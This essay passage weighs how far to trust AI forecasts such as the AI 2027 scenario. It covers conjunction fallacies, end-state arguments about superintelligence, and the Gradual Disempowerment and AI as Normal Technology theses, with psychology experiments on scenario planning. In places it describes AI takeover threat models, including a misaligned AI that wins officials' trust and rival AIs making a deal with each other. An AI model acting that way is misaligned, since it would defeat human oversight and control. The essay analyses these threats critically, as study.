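Disjunctive arguments can mislead in the opposite way. In *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, the pseudonymous writer TFD argues that if someone slightly overestimates the probability of each of many routes, almost anything starts to look likely. If the true chance of each of the eight routes were 5%, the chance of at least one happening would be 34%, less than half of 73%. TFD adds that people rarely do this calculation and just say that the case is disjunctive, which hides the overestimate.

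A shared cause also makes it less likely that at least one of several routes to an outcome will occur. Suppose that all eight routes require ministers to see AI as an emergency, which has a 30% chance, and that each route then has a 50% chance. Each route still has a 15% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is only about 30%. A forecaster therefore can't use a shared cause to defend a long chain of events and then treat the routes to its ending as independent.

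The same question can often be framed as conjunctive or disjunctive. Soares objected that Carlsmith had treated catastrophe as the outcome that requires many things to happen, when survival might require them instead. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. At 50%, 75% and 60%, that leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without all three. Calling an event conjunctive or disjunctive reveals little about its probability. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* gives the example of an event that needs ten things to happen, each with a 99% chance. The event is conjunctive, but its probability is still about 90%.

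### Typical histories and most likely histories

Lifland's reason for including unlikely events in *AI 2027*, that a 3% monthly chance of a large shock adds up to about 52% over two years, is a disjunction over time. The full breakdown shows why a forecaster can't simply write down the likeliest event for each month:

| What happens over 24 months | Probability |
|---|---|
| No shock | 48% |
| Exactly one shock, in a particular month named in advance | 1.5% |
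| Exactly one shock, in any month | 36% |
| Two or more shocks | 16% |

The quiet history is about 32 times as likely as any single history with one shock, so it gives a forecaster the best chance of getting every month right. But at least one shock is still more likely than not, and over five years, about as long as the race ending covers, the chance rises to 84%. Similarly, in a city where it rains one day in five, dry weather is the better bet for any given day, but a diary of a whole year without rain would describe the city poorly.

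A typical history resembles the likely ones in features such as how many crises occur, even if none of its particular crises is likely. Lifland told Filan that the team hadn't worked out exactly what it was aiming for. He also saw a drawback to adding strange events, because critics can point to any one of them and correctly call it improbable.

A writer can defend including a theft or a leak by citing how often such events happen, but then the forecast is that rate, and *AI 2027* doesn't give one. The 52% also holds only if a shock in one month doesn't change the chance of a shock in another. If one crisis tends to set off others, shocks will cluster, and more of the possible histories will be quiet even if the average number of shocks is the same.

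### Gary Marcus's objection and the authors' answer

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, says he thinks *AI 2027* relies mostly on storytelling. His example is the arrival of Agent-3, when the story moves from technical matters to politics and readers learn that the President and his advisers have seen the system and agree that AGI is probably imminent. Marcus objects that this hides the story's failure to explain how anyone built the system. An invented official's belief isn't evidence, though a well-written scene can make it feel like evidence. Experiments are needed to test whether vivid scenes lead readers to overestimate probabilities.

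Marcus also calls the scenario "a house of improbable longshots" and complains that its authors never estimate the probability of each one. As an illustration, he supposes that the story needs eight things to go as described, each with a 5% chance, and treats them as independent for simplicity. The chance of all eight happening is then about 4 in 100 billion. He concludes that the chance of the story's ending coming true within a decade is indistinguishable from zero.

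The calculation can't support that conclusion. Marcus made up the 5%, and the result is so small almost entirely because he assumes the events are independent. Eight events with a 5% chance each could all happen together with any probability from zero to 5%, depending on how they are connected. He also treats a scenario that happens late as if it had failed completely. He says that a late breakthrough would push the timeline back, but also that the whole scenario collapses if any single step fails. A scenario that runs three years late is wrong about the dates, but it may still be right about how governments react to AI.

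But Marcus doesn't need the calculation to show that *AI 2027* won't come true as written, and its lead author, Kokotajlo, agrees. He told Asterisk that a full story is much less likely to be true than a few targeted claims, and is certain to get many things wrong. His interviewer, Clara Collier, later said that parts of the scenario had struck her as science fiction, and asked what the narrative form adds. He replied that it complements ordinary forecasting. In his experience, writing out every step can expose plot holes that nobody can fix, or show that an idea he had dismissed makes sense. It can also raise new questions. He says he only thought to ask how chatbots would come to see their own place in the world when he reached that part of his 2021 story.

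Kokotajlo and Lifland both argue that concrete scenarios make disagreements more productive. Two people arguing about a "fast" or "slow" takeoff may mean different things by those words, and they can find out by comparing scenarios. Lifland told Filan that a scenario gives others a place to start because they can say which events they would or wouldn't expect.

These are good reasons to write and read scenarios, but not to believe one. A plot hole that nobody can fix is evidence against a scenario, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence for it, because capable writers can make many incompatible futures coherent. For example, *AI 2027* has two endings that can't both happen. Marcus's argument also has a gap, because a scenario can be wrong in most of its details and still be right in its main claims about AI and governments.

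### What "roughly right" could mean

Even a scenario's broad outline is a conjunction of several claims. This matters because defenders often say that a scenario was only meant to be roughly right. For *AI 2027*, the natural test of rough accuracy is the large points that the team meant as most likely: the timeline, misalignment and government involvement. This outline is much likelier than the full story, but if each point had a 60% chance given the ones before it, all three would hold only about 22% of the time.

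Some details matter more to the plot than others. Whether the *New York Times* or another newspaper prints the leaked memo makes no difference. The theft of Agent-2's weights matters more because it helps put DeepCent close enough behind for the committee to fear a pause. But if DeepCent caught up through its own research, the committee would have the same reason to carry on, and it would be fair to call the story roughly right on that point. If OpenBrain were two years ahead, the vote would lose its main justification, even if Chinese agents had stolen the weights in February 2027 as described.

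The list of claims to check has to be written before the events, because anyone who writes it afterwards can find a resemblance to almost any history. It also has to include claims that could turn out false. "Governments take more interest in AI" would probably come true whether AI progress was fast or slow. If its chance is 95% in a world that works as Kokotajlo's team believes and 90% in one where progress is slow, its coming true is only weak evidence that the team is right. A claim with chances of 60% and 10% in those two worlds is less likely to come true, but if it does, it multiplies the odds that the team is right by six.

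## General claims about pressures and end states

Each added detail makes a forecast less likely to be true, so a forecaster may do better to predict only the end state, or only the pressures at work. This sometimes works, but the assumptions behind a short forecast are harder to see than those behind a detailed scenario, because nobody has written them down.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

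In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky defends end-state predictions with two examples. He doesn't know what move former world chess champion Garry Kasparov will make next, and his best guess would be the same for a weaker grandmaster, but he still expects Kasparov to win. He also can't predict any of the turns a friend will take while driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive, provided that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans competently and knows the city.

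Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that building superintelligence would lead to human extinction. On the book's website, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they use the example of Stockfish, a chess program that easily beats any human. They write that as an AI becomes smarter, its individual actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that the AI will reach whatever outcome it is steering towards.

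Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a story in which an AI called Sable wipes out humanity. They state in *Resources for Part II* that the story isn't a prediction, and in *Why did you pick this setup?* that every detail is a chance to be wrong. They are confident only about the ending: "When almost all pathways have the same endpoint, that endpoint is predictable." The book compares this to predicting that an ice cube will melt, which doesn't require calculating the path of each molecule. *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes the passage and objects that the comparison implies the ending is as certain as a natural law.

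The objection is a good one because physicists can show that almost all the paths open to the molecules in an ice cube end in melted water, but nobody has a similar count for political futures. A hundred stories by the same writers would add little to the first because they would share its assumptions, although Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that ten or a hundred might be more convincing than one. They also invite doubters to write a detailed story that ends well. In their experience, such stories make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. Their prediction therefore depends on two claims, that alignment is hard and that a superhuman AI would be very powerful, and readers have to judge those separately.

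### Does the chess example carry over to governments?

Several features of chess make it safe to predict that Stockfish will win, but most of them are missing when an AI acts on a state.

| Feature of chess | An AI acting on a state |
|---|---|
| The rules are complete and never change | Governments have laws, but can change, suspend or break them |
| The opponent has one known goal | Nobody knows what goals a superhuman AI would have |
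| A huge number of past games show who tends to win | No superhuman AI has ever acted on a state |
| Both players see the whole board | Each side hides a great deal from the other |
| Both players start with equal pieces | The state starts with the army, the police and the power to tax |
| Everyone can tell when the game is over | A government could lose control by degrees, with no agreed point at which it has lost |

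The argument's most important gap is that the AI's goal is unknown. Yudkowsky himself wrote that he can predict Kasparov's win because he knows what Kasparov is trying to do "within the confines of the chess board". Without a known goal, the argument supports only the conclusion that a very capable AI would probably get what it was aiming for, which might be harmless. The usual reply, that the exact goal doesn't matter because power helps with almost any goal, is a separate and disputed premise. Carlsmith, for example, gave only a 40% chance to his premise about how hard it would be to build useful systems that don't seek power.

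Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, in a passage quoted in Lawfare's review of their book, that training a mind to succeed amounts to training it to want things. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that they define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, which assumes the conclusion that AI will pursue goals of its own. It points out that an economist can understand markets without directing them. But Lawfare also notes that businesses are trying to build more independent AI agents because they could be profitable, so the argument doesn't depend on the definition alone.

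Unequal starting positions are a further difficulty. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the chess program AlphaZero was superhuman only when both sides started with equal pieces. It puts AlphaZero at about 3,500 on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. Under the Elo formula, a player with an 800-point lead should score about 99% against a grandmaster rated 2,700:

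1 / (1 + 10^(−800/400)) ≈ 0.99

According to the post, a pawn is worth about 200 points. Giving the grandmaster four extra pawns would cancel the whole lead if their values simply added up, which they do only roughly.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a similar point in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but neither gained much political power, because political leaders controlled the resources that made their ideas useful. Lee adds that a human can get even odds against a chess program by playing the moves that a copy of it recommends. Governments facing a hostile AI could likewise ask other AIs for advice.

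Both of Lee's points depend on what people do with AI before any conflict. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 starts without an army, but officials come to trust it and deploy it, which shrinks the state's advantage. A second AI doesn't help if it is also misaligned, and in the scenario the American and Chinese AIs make a deal. Lee's defence therefore works only if at least one highly capable AI is aligned with humans.

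### Gradual Disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a structural claim that doesn't require any AI to seek power. They apply it to economies, cultures and states. For states, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and protest, and partly because governments need their labour, taxes, military service and cooperation.
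2. This need may do more than elections to keep governments responsive, though it is easy to overlook because no state has ever been without it.
3. AI will be able to replace much of what citizens provide, including work, taxable income and the staff of armies, police forces and ministries.
4. Governments will adopt it because it is cheaper and easier to control, and because those that refuse will fall behind rival states.
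5. The economy and culture won't correct this. Companies that profit from AI can use their money to influence both lawmakers and public opinion.
6. Governments will therefore have less and less reason to serve their citizens, and the change may be impossible to reverse.

This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its operators asked. Kulveit and colleagues think that one obvious remedy, taxing AI profits and sharing out the money, could make the political problem worse, because citizens would rely on the state for their income and the state would no longer need their taxes.

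Their main historical analogy is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and collects little tax from its people. Such governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and tend to be less accountable to everyone else. The analogy supports the link between taxation and accountability, but Norway is a partial exception because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Norway still taxes its citizens heavily, though, so it doesn't show whether democracy survives when a state stops needing their money. Every rentier state also still needs human soldiers and officials, so none shows what happens when that need disappears too.

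Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the account is technologically determinist, meaning that it treats technology as the main cause of social change and people as having little say. He argues that all its feedback loops make matters worse and none slows the process, and that it pays too little attention to organised opposition and social conflict. He cites the historian Alex Roland, for whom a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

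Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, but they argue that countries and companies that held back would lose out to competitors. They cite MacInnes and colleagues, who argue that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory". So the dispute is about how much choice competition leaves. Jedlička shows that Kulveit and colleagues leave out forces that could slow disempowerment, but not that those forces would be strong enough to stop it.

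Another criticism, made in *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, is that the framework assumes today's institutions are aligned with people well enough for corrective feedback to work. If they are already poorly aligned, as critics of money in politics believe, AI may be speeding up an old problem, and it is harder to tell how much of any later decline AI has caused.

### AI as Normal Technology

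Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reach a nearly opposite conclusion from another structural argument. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, published their essay, which they are expanding into a book. Its argument about institutions can be put like this:

1. A new AI method changes society only after companies turn it into products and organisations change the way they work in order to use them.
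2. These stages move at different speeds. In areas where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulators slow it down.
3. AI won't become a superintelligence that escapes these limits, an idea that the essay calls "incoherent as usually conceptualized".
4. The effects will therefore arrive over decades, and existing institutions will be able to keep humans in control.

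In slides on the essay, Narayanan illustrates the stages with coding. Large language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is a product built on them. Adoption begins when individuals make simple apps with it, and people later adapt by making software highly personalised.

The essay draws analogies with electricity and the internet. Factory owners needed decades to get the full benefit of electric power because they had to redesign their factories around it. This supports the first two premises, but the two precedents suggest different speeds. The internet reached most American homes much faster than electricity had. The two camps don't dispute the essay's general point about organisations. Even in *AI 2027*, procurement rules slow the Pentagon's use of AI in 2026.

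Some critics doubt that AI is comparable to electricity and the internet. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) finds significant flaws in the essay and stresses how different AI may be from "normal" technology. The speed at which electricity was adopted is little evidence of whether people would keep control of a technology that drafts laws and advises ministers. That part of the argument has to rest on the third premise, because the examples of electricity and the internet can't support it.

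Others object to the word "normal". Narayanan expects AI to automate a growing share of human occupations, and *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that such a world would be highly abnormal. A generally favourable review in Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars recommend recent work, predicts that the label will lead to "constructive misinterpretation".

Narayanan and Kapoor clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, that the core of their thesis is a way of understanding cause and effect between AI and society, not any specific impact. They called it "a very weak claim" that strikes many readers as almost tautological. But their original essay also described the thesis as a prediction about the foreseeable future, which isn't a weak claim. A reader could accept that AI passes through invention, products and adoption, yet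 expect each stage to take a year. Wide agreement with the framework is therefore poor evidence that change will take decades.

### How general claims fail

Thomas Malthus's argument that population growth would outrun the food supply is one of the best-known structural claims. The pressure he described was real, but farm yields rose and birth rates later fell. A structural claim usually describes one force, while the outcome depends on all of them, including those nobody has thought of yet. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) lists Malthus among failed predictions of catastrophe, along with Yudkowsky's claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". That claim failed even though it specified an end state and left out most of the path. The review adds that someone can be wrong repeatedly and still be right in the end.

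Yudkowsky's earlier claim at least had a deadline. A claim without one can be almost certain to come true and still be of little use. If a government has a constant 2% chance each year of losing control of its AI systems, the chance that this happens within ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, and the chance within a hundred years is about 87%. Someone who says "it will happen eventually" is probably right, but it probably won't happen in the decade an official is planning for.

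A claim can also be worded so that almost any outcome seems to fit. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder form of their scenario, "relative disempowerment", in which the economy grows, crime falls, public services improve and elections continue, but people lose influence over what their government does. This is a coherent possibility, but prosperity and working elections then don't count against the theory. Narayanan and Kapoor's term "normal" covers everything from a modest productivity gain to changes as large as those that followed electricity, so changes on that scale don't count against their claim.

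Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory predicts only what future superintelligences will do, and nothing testable about earlier systems, so it can't be checked before it is too late. The three run an AI company and open by saying their critics think its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer. Their point is still fair, but it applies to optimists too. If two people agree about everything that will happen before superintelligence arrives, but one expects it to be fatal and the other expects it to be safe, no earlier event can favour either view.

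Warnings can also fail to come true because people act on them. The Guardian counts Y2K, the fear that computers would malfunction at the start of 2000, among the predictions that proved wrong. But companies and governments had repaired many systems by then, so the lack of a disaster doesn't show what would have happened without the repairs. If legislatures restrict the use of AI in government because of *Gradual Disempowerment*, its supporters and critics may never agree on whether the paper was right.

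### Why both arguments can sound right

"Competition pushes governments to adopt AI" and "large organisations adopt new technology slowly" can both be true. They describe opposing forces but not how strong either force is. A reader who hears only one of these arguments will find it convincing because its mechanism is familiar and has historical examples.

Whether an institution has time to adapt to a pressure can depend on how fast the pressure grows. Suppose taxes on AI profits provide 1% of a government's revenue. If that share doubles every two years, it will reach half in about 11 years, but if it doubles every eight years, it will take about 45. The mechanism is the same in both cases, but a parliament that needs ten years to agree on new safeguards would barely finish in time in the first and have plenty of time in the second.

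Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about the speed of change while Kulveit and colleagues are right about its direction. But they disagree about whether extra time helps. Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption lets institutions learn and adjust, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think each year of adoption gives the companies and agencies that benefit from AI more influence over the people who would have to restrain it.

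More AI in government offices would favour neither account, because both predict it. These observations over the next few years would be more useful:

| What to watch | Favours *Gradual Disempowerment* | Favours *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a working AI product to routine use in courts, hospitals and armies | Falls to a year or two as governments copy each other | Stays long, even for products that work well |
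| Human review of AI decisions in public offices | Becomes a formality, and officials stop correcting errors | Officials keep finding and correcting errors |
| Countries and companies that insist on human review | Fall behind, then drop the requirement | Keep up with their rivals and keep the requirement |
| Governments that come to rely less on taxing wages | Become less responsive to voters | Remain as responsive as before |

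The third row is the most informative because it tests whether competition removes the choice to hold back. The fourth tests the central link in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but the evidence may take much longer to appear. Workers' share of American GDP has stayed at about 60% for over a century, and a fall would show only that a precondition had been met.

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the complexity of legislation. They do not specify what level would mean that people had lost meaningful influence. Until someone sets thresholds and dates, supporters of either account could interpret the same figures as support for their view.

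### When a general claim deserves more trust than a story

A general claim is more reliable than a story when different routes lead to the same result without depending on the same doubtful premise. "Foreign states will try to steal the weights of leading AI models" is a good example. Several states have a motive, they could use hackers or insiders, and the claim doesn't require superhuman AI. "AI will take control of governments" also covers many routes, but most of them require an AI that is both extremely capable and misaligned. Making the claim without the specific route described in *AI 2027* doesn't make those two conditions more likely.

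Evidence that the mechanism has worked before also makes a general claim more credible, especially if it includes cases where the expected result didn't follow. The claim should also account for the forces that push the other way. Wack could do this for the oil producers by comparing each country's reserves with its need for money. Nobody can yet make a similar comparison between the pressure on governments to hand decisions to AI and their ability to resist it.

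A general claim is merely vaguer than a detailed story if it drops the names and dates but keeps the story's assumptions, or if it is so weak that hardly anything could contradict it. For example, the claim that a government afraid of falling behind in AI comes under pressure to centralise the work is safer than the account of nationalisation in *AI 2027*. But an official can learn very little from it about whether China will nationalise its AI companies.

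## Experiments on how stories change judgment

Adding a detail to a forecast can make it sound more probable, even though it can't make it more probable. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested this in July 1982 on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul and published the results in 1983. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations.

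Estimates for the suspension alone averaged 0.14%. Estimates for the invasion and the suspension together averaged 0.47%, more than three times as high, although under the conjunction rule they should have been no higher. Two similar questions, one of them for 245 Canadian students, gave smaller gaps:

| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US and Soviet Union suspend relations: 0.14% | Soviet Union invades Poland, and relations are suspended: 0.47% |
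| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls 30%: 0.36% |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes a flood that drowns over 1,000: 3.1% |

### Why a cause makes an outcome sound likelier

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman thought a causal link between the events could produce it, and they tested this by removing the link. They told 115 students that a health survey had picked a Mr F at random from the men of British Columbia. Of these students, 58% thought Mr F was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. In another version, the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr G, whose age could not help explain Mr F's heart attack, and only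 29% made the mistake.

Motives have a similar effect. Students ranked the possible conclusions of a police investigation into a businessman by likelihood. On average, they ranked "killed one of his employees" below the same killing done to stop the employee from talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive tends to raise the judged probability of an act when the motive is reasonable, fairly likely in itself, and would not have occurred to the reader unprompted. *AI 2027* includes many such motives. For example, the Oversight Committee's vote to carry on is easier to believe because a rival is close behind.

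The Istanbul experiment shows that the two groups' answers can't both be right, but it doesn't show which was wrong, and that matters for anyone trying to correct for the effect. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so no individual broke the conjunction rule. Mentioning Poland may have made a remote chain of events feel real, or the forecasters who saw the version without Poland may never have thought of it and guessed too low. The superpowers kept up relations in 1983, but with probabilities this small, one year's outcome can't show which group's estimates were better.

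Tversky and Kahneman also warn that they built their problems to produce errors. The results show that experienced forecasters can make the mistake, but not how often they make it in ordinary work.

### Do wording and frequencies explain it?

The best-known example of the conjunction fallacy concerns Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares deeply about discrimination. Many people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. One objection is that readers who see both statements take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, quotes the reply that Tversky and Kahneman also ran a version in which nobody saw both. Participants in that version ranked five statements from most probable (1) to least probable (5). They still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable, with an average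 rank of 3.3 compared with 4.4 for the bank teller.

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig also objected that "and" is ambiguous, since "bank tellers and feminists" could mean everyone in either group, and argued that the fallacy would disappear if people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities. He and Kahneman ran three experiments in 2001, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and got mixed results. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with 1,032 online participants in a preregistered study, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021). Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description.

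The average answer was 9.9 for bank tellers and 18.8 for bank tellers and feminists. It was 19.6 for the clumsier "bank tellers and are feminists", which rules out the reading Hertwig had in mind. So neither of his explanations accounts for the Linda result. But the fallacy doesn't occur in every case. The same participants also read about James, a college dropout from a bohemian family, and estimated that 18.4 of 100 people like him were Republicans and that 15.2 were Republicans and artists.

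Frequencies do help when the same person answers both questions. In another version of the health survey, Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of the men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks. About 65% gave a higher number for the narrower group. When other students estimated how many men out of 100 belonged to each group, 25% made the same error. That share fell to 11% among students who also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55.

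Each participant in Chandrashekar and colleagues' study saw only one description of Linda, so they could not compare descriptions and catch the inconsistency. Readers of *AI 2027* are in much the same position, because they see the detailed version of each claim without the plain version beside it.

### Splitting an event into cases

Even a description that adds no new condition can change a judgment. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. A description brings some evidence to mind, and the theory calls the strength of that evidence its support, written s. The judged probability of a hypothesis H, when the alternative is A, is then:

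s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Suppose a reader is asked how likely a government is to lose control of its AI systems. From the evidence that comes to mind, she gives losing control a support of 20 and keeping control a support of 80, so she answers 20%. Someone then asks her about losing control "through hacking, through officials who defer to an AI's advice, or in any other way". The event is the same, but the examples bring more evidence to mind. If they double its support to 40, her answer rises to 40/120, or 33%. Listing ways that governments keep control would instead lower her original answer. If the list raised the support for keeping control from 80 to 120, she would answer 20/140, or 14%.

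Tversky and Koehler call this splitting "unpacking". They found that unpacking a hypothesis raised its judged probability and unpacking the alternative lowered it. They also found that the judged probabilities of two opposite outcomes add up to one. With three or more outcomes, the total tends to be higher because people compare each outcome with a vague "anything else".

People might take a list of examples as a hint that the examples are common. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked participants to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Participants had no reason to treat a telephone digit as a hint, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

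Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for scoring experts' political forecasts, found a similar effect when political experts worked through scenarios for different futures. The experts raised their probabilities for those futures until they added up to more than 100%, even though only one of the futures could happen.

An expert who notices that their probabilities add up to more than 100% can scale them back. Suppose four futures start at 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%, and vivid scenarios raise each by half. The total is now 150%, and dividing each figure by 1.5 restores the originals. If only the 30% future gets a scenario, it rises to 45% and the total to 115%. Scaling back then leaves that future at 39%, still above the original 30%. Someone who reads one scenario and never writes down the alternatives can't make even this partial correction, because they have no total to check.

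Unpacking an event, by naming an example of it, can lower people's estimates of its probability. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, gave 162 British and American students questions such as how likely it was that Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves stuffed animals, hated some types of pets. Some students saw the plain question. Others saw a version that named a likely example, "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or an unlikely one, "horses or some other types of pets". The average answer to the plain questions was 56.2%. Likely examples made no clear difference, at 57.3%, but unlikely ones lowered the average to 44.6%.

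A reader who finds the ending of *AI 2027* absurd may come away thinking a loss of control is less likely than if she had read only the plain claim, even though one unconvincing example doesn't make the other ways it could happen any less likely.

### Imagining an outcome

Merely imagining an event may make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory. Carter won, so their forecasts were also more accurate, but only because they happened to have been asked to imagine that outcome.

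Some of the students also had to explain the victory, but this made no further difference. Carroll concluded that an event seems more likely when it comes to mind easily, whether or not anyone has worked out how it could happen. This is a problem for scenario forecasts because their writers hope the steps will persuade readers, who may instead be responding to how easily they can picture the outcome.

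In a companion experiment with less clear results, Carroll asked 93 undergraduates to imagine a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record. Both experiments compared groups that had imagined opposite outcomes, so they measured the difference between the groups but not how much imagining an outcome changed either group's predictions.

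Imagination can also improve judgment. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes 2021 research in which Sinclair and colleagues combined facts about the pandemic with an exercise in imagining its consequences, and people's perception of the risks improved. The facts gave participants something to compare the imagined scene with, whereas Carroll's students had no comparable figure for Carter's chances.

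### Tests of scenario planning

One aim of scenario planning is to make people less sure of any single future. The two early experiments that tested this reached opposite results. Schoemaker (1993) had MBA students forecast figures such as profit margins and market shares for strategic issues of their own choosing. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) had psychology undergraduates forecast matters such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago five decades ahead. Students who used one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group.

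Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, suggest two possible reasons for the disagreement. Schoemaker had no control group, and his students knew more about what they were forecasting. The two experiments also measured confidence differently, one by the width of a range and the other by how sure people said they were of a single number.

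Phadnis and colleagues then ran three workshops with practitioners, including transport executives, government planners and heads of freight companies, to advise American transport agencies on what to build for the next 30 years. Before the workshop, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. They then read one scenario, discussed it in a group and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in that future. They answered the original questions again, heard what the other groups had concluded about the other scenarios, and answered them a third time.

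Using several scenarios barely changed experts' average confidence. At the second workshop, held at an ocean port, experts changed 198 of 285 judgments between the first and last questionnaires, but the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out, and average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4%.

A single scenario had a more consistent effect. When a group of experts at the port had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of its members' changes of opinion about that investment were in its favour, compared with 47% across all investments. When the group had found an investment wasteful, 69% of the changes went against it, compared with 53% overall. Experts who had been certain at the start changed their answers about half as often as the average, though they could not become more certain.

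At the third workshop, 27 experts chose between more and less flexible ways of investing. After they had considered several scenarios, the share of answers favouring the least flexible option, committing to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%.

None of the workshops had a control group, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice. Some answers would probably have changed between two questionnaires a few days apart even without the scenarios. The experts also chose which investments suited their scenario themselves and discussed them with colleagues, so the scenario may not be the only cause of their later answers. In the third workshop, the questionnaire identified the more flexible options, and participants who had spent a day hearing about uncertainty could have guessed which answer was expected.

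The finding about single scenarios is still a useful warning, since most people who read *AI 2027* don't read three contrasting scenarios alongside it. An official who has just read about the theft of Agent-2's weights will probably be more in favor of spending money on security. The spending might be justified, but its success in one story is a poor reason to approve it.

### Has anyone measured accuracy?

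These experiments can't show whether scenario planning makes forecasts more accurate. Phadnis and colleagues asked for advice about the next 30 years and recorded how it changed. Kuhn and Sniezek's forecasts can't be checked until the 2040s. Lower confidence is an improvement only for people who were overconfident to begin with, and a preference for flexible plans helps only if flexibility turns out to be needed.

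A forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped run comes closer to a test, because its organisers scored the forecasts. Some participants received training in probability, and others in scenarios, for less than an hour a year. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, describes this as a rare case in which training people against their biases helped. But the scenario training included checking assumptions, considering best and worst cases, and making the probabilities of all options add up to 100%. Its success is better evidence that those habits help than that reading a long story does.

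The wider literature has the same gap. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review by researchers at the RAND Corporation and RAND Europe, covers 52 works that evaluate scenarios. It found "little compelling evidence" for the large benefits often claimed for scenarios. Only one of the works measured the effect on an organisation's performance. That study found that companies using scenarios in two British industries, water supply and IT consulting, had higher profits and returns on capital. Phadnis and colleagues point out that this may be because stronger companies are more likely to take up scenario planning.

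Supporters are still more confident than this record justifies. In 2026, Chermack and five colleagues, including Schoemaker and Phadnis, wrote of the method's "proven advantages". The four new articles they introduce, including the climate-report and NASA studies, can show how organisations use scenarios, but showing that scenarios improve their judgment would require a controlled comparison.

### What a reader should correct for

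A reader can prevent some of these errors by writing down her estimate of the plain claim before she opens the scenario. Suppose she gives a 10% chance that any foreign state will steal a leading American AI model's weights by the end of 2027. After reading *AI 2027*, she feels there is a 25% chance that Chinese agents will do it. Those figures contradict each other, as the forecasters' answers did in Istanbul, and she can fix them by lowering the 25% or raising the 10%.

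She can decide by asking what the scenario taught her. If she had only thought about hackers, and learned from the story that a company insider could help, she has a reason to raise the 10%, perhaps to 15%. If she only gained a clear picture of the theft, she should keep it at 10%. In either case, her probability of theft by Chinese agents has to stay below her probability of theft by any state. It may help to imagine 100 futures and count the thefts by any state first, then those by Chinese agents.

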